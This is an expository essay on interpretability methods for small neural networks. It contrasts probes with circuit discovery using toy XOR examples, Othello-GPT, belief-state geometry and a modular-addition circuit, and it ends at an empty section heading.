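# Probing Small Neural Networks Compared with Finding Circuits and Locating Features

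## What probes, features and circuits are, and why small networks are used to compare them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. A network is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. The fixed numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Each input also produces its own set of numbers inside the network, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

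A probe is a second, much smaller model trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry that property in a form the probe can read. Other methods search for the parts of the network that produce its output. Feature localisation searches for the place where the network holds a given variable and through which that variable affects the output, while circuit discovery searches for the connected parts that together carry out a behaviour. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides the field into methods that locate the components behind a prediction and methods that decode the information stored in them.

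Researchers who use these methods disagree about what counts as an explanation. Some are satisfied with reading a network's internal state. Others want to find the part of the network that holds this state and passes it on to the output, and still others want the whole circuit and the algorithm it runs. This disagreement is hard to settle on a large language model, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand, but researchers can settle much of it empirically on a network small enough to check by hand.

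### The parts of a transformer

Many of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in small tasks, single symbols) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running total, called the residual stream, and most later work adopts this description. The total starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. A researcher can therefore split the stream at any layer into the embedding and what each layer has added so far.

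Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. Ferrando and colleagues write its output at position i as the sum of a_ij · x_j · W_OV over all positions j up to and including i, where x_j is the stream at position j. The attention weights a_ij are positive, add up to one, and are computed by comparing the vectors at i and j. They determine which positions the head reads, and the matrix W_OV determines what it copies from them. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers just after the non-linear step are the MLP's neurons.

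### Probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to the activations of each layer of several image-recognition networks. Each of these probes has the form

softmax(Wx + b)

where x is the vector of activations, W is a matrix with one row per category, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network alone; Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers. There is a reason for keeping them linear. The last layer of a classifier is itself a linear map followed by softmax, so a linear probe measures how far an earlier layer has already put the answer into the form that the last layer needs. Fitting one is also a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

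On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the sixteenth. A layer cannot add information about the input that the layer below it lacked, so Alain and Bengio attribute the drop to a change in the information's form. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal printout of the same file can contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. They also found that, on handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's score can therefore partly reflect layers that have learned nothing, which is one reason later researchers added controls to their probes.

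*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces similar classifiers in language research back to 2015. Researchers used the method widely between 2016 and 2019, testing layer after layer for syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. This work produced a long catalogue of what activations contain.

### Features and circuits

Research on circuits began with the study of networks' weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and proposed that features are the basic units of a network. It identifies each feature with a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer and in the simplest case a single neuron. It uses "circuit" to mean a subgraph of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them.

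Their main example is a family of neurons that each respond to curves in one orientation. The connections from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer are positive along the line of a curve and zero or slightly negative around it, so how the neurons detect curves can be read from the weights. To check this explanation, they set the weights of a replacement by hand to follow the same pattern, and it behaved much like the original neurons.

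Elhage and colleagues found the best-known small circuit in a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. After the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. A head in the second layer uses this information to attend from the final B to the position of C, and copies C into the prediction. Without the first head, the second could not identify C as the token that came after B.

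Researchers test whether a component or direction matters by ablating it, which means removing or replacing it and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, the average activation, random noise or the activation from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists all four and warns that zeroing usually puts the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training. To remove a direction u of unit length from an activation vector h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along u: h′ = h − (h·u)u.

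Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Typically one input is "clean" and the other is a "corrupted" version with a different right answer. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. When a hypothesised algorithm predicts the new output, researchers call the patch an interchange intervention.

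### Two bits, one of them idle

The smallest useful example has a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of two units. The first unit holds a random bit a and the second holds an independent random bit b, so h = (a, b). From here on, b means this bit, not a probe's offsets. The four states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) occur equally often. The task is to output a, which the output layer does by multiplying the first unit by 1 and the second by 0.

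A linear probe for b scores 100%, because the rule "answer 1 if the second unit exceeds one half" is always right. Yet setting the second unit to zero on every input leaves the output equal to a, so the network's accuracy does not change. Zeroing the first unit instead makes the output 0 on every input, which is correct only when a is 0, so accuracy drops to 50%. Patching also shows that the output depends on the first unit and not the second. Copying the first unit from a run in state (1,0) into a run in state (0,1) changes the state to (1,1) and the output from 0 to 1. Copying the second unit instead leaves the output at 0.

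The probe's success with b was therefore genuine, and it revealed nothing about how the network produces its answer.

Consider next the property a XOR b, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Nothing in the network computes it. A non-linear probe can nonetheless read it perfectly. One with two hidden units of its own could use the formula

max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

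which gives 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four states in the order above. The probe does the computing here, from ingredients that the layer supplies.

No linear probe can match this. Suppose a linear rule answers 1 whenever w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. Getting the two mixed states right requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Getting (0,0) and (1,1) right requires c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, a contradiction. A linear rule can get at most three of the four states right, or 75%, for instance by answering 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. The usual fitting procedure may do worse. When the four states are equally common, the standard training loss is lowest with all the probe's weights at zero, and the probe then gives each answer a probability of 50% in every state.

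A small change to the example shows why researchers look for directions as well as units. Let the layer hold h = (a + b, a − b), and let the output be half the sum of the two units, which is again a. Each unit now mixes both bits, so zeroing either one spoils the output. But b lies along a single direction, (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves (a, a), from which the network still outputs a.

### Six claims that one can make about a network

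Using this example, we can distinguish six statements that are easy to confuse in reports on networks. Each requires more evidence than the one before.

1. The information is present. Some function of the activations, however complicated, recovers the property. This holds for a, for b and for a XOR b. It is a weak claim, since it holds for any function of the input at all until some layer discards what that function needs.
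2. It is linearly readable. This holds for a and b but not for a XOR b.
3. It is used, in the sense that changing it inside the network changes the output in the expected way. Only a passes.
4. It is held in this place. In the original layer a sits in the first unit; in the mixed version it sits along the direction (1, 1), and a researcher who named either unit as its home would be wrong.
5. These parts compute it by this algorithm. Suppose a is itself the parity of eight input bits, that is, 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The earlier layers might fold in the bits one after another, or combine them in pairs, or count the ones and check whether the count is odd. The layer h = (a, b) looks the same in all three cases, and no measurement on it can tell them apart.
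6. The account is complete: nothing outside it contributes to the behaviour on any input. For the output step of the two-bit network this takes four checks. For a real circuit it is a tall order. Barez and colleagues put the share of behaviour that a circuit typically explains at 60 to 80% of the variance.

The claims are ordered by how much evidence they require, but a later claim does not necessarily imply all the earlier ones. For example, a network can use information that no linear probe finds. If the task had been to output a XOR b, with a further layer after h to compute it, a linear probe on h would still have reached only 75% accuracy in predicting a XOR b.

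The test for use can also miss information that the network uses. If the layer had a third unit holding a second copy of a, and the output were the larger of the two copies, zeroing either copy alone would change nothing, even though the network depends entirely on a. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that unchanged performance after a removal does not show that the information was unused, because a second copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

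Some disputes over features are about which of these claims the word "feature" implies. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, in practice a direction, so b is a feature. Barez and colleagues also require the structure to be causally relevant, so by their definition the network has no feature for b, however well a probe reads it. They therefore hold that a probe alone can establish that information is present and suggest hypotheses, but cannot establish that the model uses the information. Olah and colleagues reported circuits in InceptionV1 that compute XOR over visual properties. Their evidence was the connections between neurons. A successful XOR probe would not have been enough, because an XOR probe also succeeds on the two-bit layer.

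### What small networks offer

Researchers have to guess which variables matter in a language model, but an artificial task removes much of the guesswork. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) concerns transformers trained on nested brackets, where correct closing depends on which brackets are still open. After the sequence ( [ { } the depth is 2 and the next bracket to close is the square one. The rules of the task give both values at every position, so each probe has an exact target and nobody has to label data by hand. A regression predicts the depth, and a softmax classifier predicts which bracket is on top of the stack of open brackets. Researchers still need probes and interventions to find out whether a given network tracks these variables or relies on a shortcut that agrees with them on the training data.

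Small tasks also tend to have few inputs. Addition modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 input pairs, and a computer can run a small network on every one of them and intervene on every run. Claims about all inputs can therefore be tested without sampling. By contrast, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts, too many to test. Olah and colleagues observe that statements about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning, and that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Completeness, the hardest of the six claims, can be established only under roughly these conditions.

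Small networks also take little compute to train, so a researcher can train dozens that differ only in their random starting weights and check whether the same direction or circuit appears each time. A result from one copy might be an accident of that copy. Barez and colleagues include agreement across random seeds (the numbers that fix such random choices) among their tests of any interpretability finding. Known tasks are useful for studying larger networks too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses parity and a task called S₃, built on the ways of reordering three objects, to study pretrained language models after further training. It uses four seeds and compares each removal with the removal of random subspaces of equal size. Without that comparison, a drop in accuracy after an ablation might mean only that removing anything of that size does damage.

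All this narrows the scope of the findings. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a statement about one circuit covers far less than a statement about how a whole model behaves. They hope that, with enough effort, researchers can break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits.

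## The view that a readable internal state is an explanation

Suppose a network trained on a board game predicts a move, and someone asks why. One answer is a list of the attention heads and neurons that took part. A simpler answer is that the network keeps track of the board, and the move is legal in the current position.

The case for probing rests on the simpler answer, which explains the network's moves by the board state it tracks. A player would explain a move the same way, and we can use this explanation to predict what the network will do on boards nobody has tried. It also applies to a second network that started from different random weights and tracks the same board with different neurons, whereas a list of neurons would have to be rewritten.

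The simpler answer counts as an explanation only if a probe can recover the variables that govern the task, and editing those variables inside the network changes the output as the task's rules predict. In the two-bit network, b meets only the first requirement. Once a variable meets both, a researcher can describe the network's behaviour in terms of the task. Which head carries which piece of information is still a real question, but it is about a lower level, like asking which transistor in a calculator holds a digit of the sum.

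### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change tiles far from where the disc lands.

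In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, to continue transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts list only the tile where each disc was put, with no rules, no colours and no hint that there is a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised transcripts cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

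They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. On a network with random weights it was 27 to 29%, so training the network seemed to have added little. With a non-linear probe that had one hidden layer, the error rate fell to 1.7% at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

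To test whether the network uses this representation, they picked a tile and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that tile changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise mix in information from the unedited board. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edits reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that legal play can never reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence, since the network could not have learned a response to them from any training game.

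The edits also explain individual predictions. Li and colleagues changed each tile in turn and recorded how much the probability of a predicted move fell. The tiles with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

### A better target for the same network

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network and changed only the probe target, from whether a disc was black or white to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for black, white and empty was about 75% accurate at nearly every layer. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty was 91% accurate at the earliest layer and 99.5% at the last. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and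 found that the same change of target raised accuracy from about 75% to 99.5%.

The XOR example explains why the colour probe failed. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. Colour is therefore a XOR-like combination of two simpler facts, and no linear probe can compute it from them. About 47% of tiles are empty, so a linear probe that finds every empty tile and guesses the colour of the rest would score 47% plus half of 53%, or about 74%. This is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. The non-linear probe probably succeeded because it could combine the two facts itself.

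Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only about 35% for a linear probe on a random network. This baseline is suspiciously low, since always answering "empty" would beat it and the linear colour probes that Li and colleagues fitted to a random network were 71 to 73% accurate. Li and colleagues' result is the fairer baseline, and the 99.5% accuracy on the trained network is still far above it.

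Editing became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues took the direction that the linear probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

where x is the stream, p is the probe's direction for the desired state of the tile, and α sets the size of the push. Errors against the edited board fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method (0.12). They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

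A wrong probe target can lead to a wrong conclusion about the representation, even when every measurement is sound. Li and colleagues measured the colour probes correctly, and their edits worked. But on any one board, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, so the edits could not reveal a better way to label the discs. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A person watching the game sees black and white, but the network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and the rules are the same for each.

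They also doubt that there is always a fact about which target is natural. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance. But the law of gravity uses squared distance, so we could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity that matters.

A probe trained on the right target may still miss other variables the network uses. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also read which tiles the latest move flipped, and that subtracting this "flipped" direction cuts errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Legality depends only on the current board, so someone working from the rules would have had no particular reason to look for this variable.

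### Belief states

A theory that specifies the probe's target in advance would leave less room for preconceptions. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) took such a theory from the mathematics of optimal prediction. In Othello the list of moves determines the board exactly, but in many other processes the visible tokens leave the underlying state uncertain, and an observer can work out only how probable each state is. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would calculate from the tokens so far.

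Their training data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few hidden states and, at each step, emits a token and moves to a new state (possibly the same one) with fixed probabilities. For each token x there is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after the token x it becomes

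η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x at all, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that moves.

One of their processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Its matrix for A has these rows:

| From state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
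|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The matrices for B and C follow the same pattern but favour states 2 and 3 respectively. An observer who has seen nothing starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an A, the formula gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), so the model is probably in state 1. If a B follows, the belief becomes about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The order matters, since B followed by A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

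Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. When Shai and colleagues plotted the belief states for all sequences, the points formed a fractal, a figure whose parts resemble the whole. The matrices alone determine this figure, so researchers can predict its exact shape from the theory before training a network.

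They then trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-number residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3, using contexts of up to ten tokens. They ran every possible input through it and fitted a linear regression

b ≈ Wa + c

from the final-layer activations a to the correct belief states b. The regression found a flat two-dimensional slice of the stream in which the activations formed the predicted fractal.

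A regression with enough dimensions can find patterns by chance, but W and c together contain only 195 numbers, while there are 59,049 sequences of length ten alone. Shai and colleagues also fitted the regression on 20% of the data and got a similar error on the rest. In another control, they kept the fractal but shuffled which input went with which point, and the regression then sent every input to the middle of the triangle. The figure also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

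In the Mess3 process, the ideal probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the same holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. Anyone who knows the right next-token probabilities can therefore calculate the belief state, and the network is trained to predict those probabilities. The belief state may be readable from the network only because the network represents its next-token predictions.

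Shai and colleagues ruled this alternative out with a second process, which emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Distances between next-token predictions fitted much worse (R² = 0.31). However, the regression recovered the belief states only from the activations of all layers joined together. Shai and colleagues expected the last layer to lose some detail, because that layer is used only to predict the next token.

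These results show with unusual precision that belief states can be read from the network's internal state, but that is only half of the case for probing. Shai and colleagues did not edit the belief states to see whether predictions changed accordingly, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses them to carry out Bayesian updating.

### Checking that the probe is not doing the work

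A large enough probe could work out the Othello board by itself from activations that only preserve the moves, as the XOR probe did with the two-bit layer. Li and colleagues' test on a random network helps to rule this out. Such a network also preserves some information about the moves, but their non-linear probe was right only about 74% of the time on it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more direct check on what a probe can learn by itself. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, the probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

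| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved its accuracy largely by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and more than tripled its selectivity. Less training data and a penalty on large weights could also help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

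Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe that memorises.

Even with random tags, success on a control task may not come from the probe alone, because a representation that contains word identity already contains what the probe needs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that queries the language model through prompts instead of using a separate classifier. The method's 74% accuracy on the control task would make it the least selective of those compared, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite.

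*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task as well. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best model only memorises each word's tag. The control therefore measures a probe's capacity to memorise words and may miss other ways in which a probe can learn a task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly one can encode the correct labels using the activations, counting the bits needed to describe the probe. A large probe that has to memorise then scores badly without a separate control task, and researchers do not have to tune the probe's size by hand.

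A probe's control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this second control.

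None of these checks would have corrected the first account of Othello-GPT, because the non-linear colour probe beat its random baseline by a wide margin and the edits based on it worked. Controls test whether a probe's success reflects the network, but they cannot be used to identify a better property to probe for.

### Why linear probes succeed

It is somewhat surprising that linear probes work so well on networks with so many non-linear steps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture requires this. The final layer and the part of an attention head that copies information are linear maps of the residual stream h. Suppose such a step reads a property from the stream as w·h, where w is a fixed list of weights. If two inputs give the same reading, their values of h can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So everything the step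 reads about the property must lie along w, whatever else the input contains.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but much of the conclusion is already in the assumption. The theorem shows that properties some linear step can recover have a fixed direction or subspace. It does not show that every variable a network uses can be recovered this way. The representation of the Othello board, for example, passes through further non-linear layers before it becomes a list of legal moves, so the output layer alone does not require that representation to be linear.

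Saurez and colleagues also tested a small transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, where the answer is one of 97 remainders. They replaced the usual linear output layer with a small MLP. The network still reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe for the answer on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the network instead arranged the numbers around a circle, which turns the arithmetic into rotation, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. A network with a non-linear output layer can therefore learn a linear representation of the answer, but it does not have to.

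The XOR process provides similar evidence. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, although the networks they trained did represent them linearly. Linear readability therefore depends partly on which solutions training tends to find. A linear probe may fail because the variable is absent, because the network holds it in another form, or because the researcher chose the wrong target.

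### When a readable state counts as a representation

Philosophers have tried to say what more a readable state needs before it counts as a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a system that performs some task:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
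- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong.

Only one of the first two conditions holds for b in the two-bit network. The same can happen in Othello-GPT, where Hazineh and colleagues report layers in which the board is readable but editing it has little effect. The third condition is there because representation is supposed to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. For example, a thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a freezing room misrepresents the temperature, but an unfrozen puddle does not.

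The Othello edits give some evidence for misrepresentation. After an edit, the residual stream indicates a black disc where the transcript implies a white one, and the network predicts the moves that would be legal if the disc were black. But the researchers caused this error. The evidence would be stronger if the network's own rare illegal moves turned out to be legal on the board that the probe reads.

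Not everyone accepts the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not mention error. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which a general account should avoid. This objection matters less for a small network with only one task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes, because its standards already test whether a model's beliefs are accurate and whether the model's behaviour gets worse when they become less accurate.

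Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original Othello study, give a more mathematical standard in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). In their setup, a network receives information about a world W only through its input X. It turns X into internal activations Z, and Z into an output Y. The activations contain a world model M if one simple function g, such as a linear probe, maps Z to M and another simple function maps W to the same M. For Othello-GPT, W is the game, X is the list of moves, M is the board labelled mine, yours and empty, and g is the linear probe.

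Both functions must be simple, because otherwise almost anything would qualify. An arbitrary g could compute the board from the moves by itself. Accurate behaviour is not enough either, because a program could play perfect noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences without tracking the board.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. This condition is strict because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some facts about the world, so a linear map inside a language model may have little to do with what the network learned. In Othello, whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the move list, so "empty" fails this condition and the evidence of learning has to come from "mine" and "yours".

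A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. Othello-GPT's board model passes this test. A full board has no legal moves whatever the colours of its discs, so the output can't determine the board. Mess3 fails if we take the output to be next-token probabilities, because the belief state is a linear function of them. The XOR process passes, which is another reason to give its result more weight than Mess3's prettier fractal.

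Finally, a world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. A causally complete model would fully support the case for probing, because researchers could describe the rest of the network's computation as a function of the board and predict the effect of any edit. The definition also allows for *local* world models, which hold only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems, and they treat all the equations as approximate.

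Othello-GPT's internal board affects its predictions but probably does not fully explain them. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. This held even when they required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that make each move legal. Yet editing the board late in the game still worked, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use the board alongside shortcuts that do not need all of it.

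## The view that an explanation must give the circuit

A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing that board changes the predicted moves. But these results don't show how the network works out which discs each move turned over, or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Supporters of circuits think an explanation should describe those steps. They want it to identify the parts of the network that produce a behaviour, the connections between them, and the algorithm they carry out.

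The main practical reason to require the circuit is that it helps us predict what a network will do. Suppose two networks add two-digit numbers correctly, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up stored answers. A probe can read the sum from both, so its success does not help us predict which network could also add three-digit numbers. Kästner and Crook give a real example in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, an image network called CLIP classified the apple as a phone, which ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect. Researchers could easily explain and predict the mistake once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

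Those neurons are only a small part of CLIP. The best example of a whole circuit comes from a much smaller network.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, so the numbers wrap round to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. The input is "a b =", where a and b are here whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer c before the final softmax. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

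It does this by placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so the wrapping takes care of itself. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
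2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) for every c. This is only a weighted sum of the two values from step 2, so a linear layer can do it.
4. The network repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the results.

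We can follow the steps by hand with modulus 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, so that w = 2π/7. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for a, and −0.90 and −0.43 for b. The identities then give

cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

and, in the same way, sin(9w) = 0.97. These are also the cosine and sine for the number 2, which is the right answer, since 9 = 7 + 2. The scores for each c are as follows.

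| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 added | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer already scores highest with one frequency, but its neighbours score fairly close to it. With modulus 113 they would be much closer, because the best wrong answers score 0.998 for any single frequency. Adding frequencies widens the gap, since a wrong answer near the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

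### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues began with the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embedding matrix and found only six frequencies of non-negligible size. Later layers make significant use of five of them. They then multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the final layer's matrix to get a map from neurons to logits. Almost all of this map consists of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the map's size.

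The ten directions resemble linear probes, but Nanda and colleagues took them from the network's weights instead of training them on labels. The predicted sines and cosines of w(a+b) explain 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations along these directions. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Five cosine terms, each with one fitted coefficient, explain 95% of the variance in 1.4 million output logits.

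They also tested the algorithm with ablations. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss (a penalty that grows as the right answer becomes less probable) from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from a uniform guess over 113 answers. Keeping only the ten directions cut the original loss in half. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values that the formulas give raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This replacement is the most informative test because it checks a claim about what the neurons compute, while removing a direction shows only that the direction matters.

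The circuit also explained a puzzling effect in training known as grokking. Networks on this task first memorise their training examples and do badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the ordinary measures of performance hardly changed. Accuracy on new examples jumped afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

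The explanation is still approximate. The formulas fit 79 of the neurons less well, and 5% of the variance in the logits is unexplained. The explanation also applies to particular networks rather than to modular addition in general. Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results with other depths and prime moduli, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

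### Searching for circuits automatically

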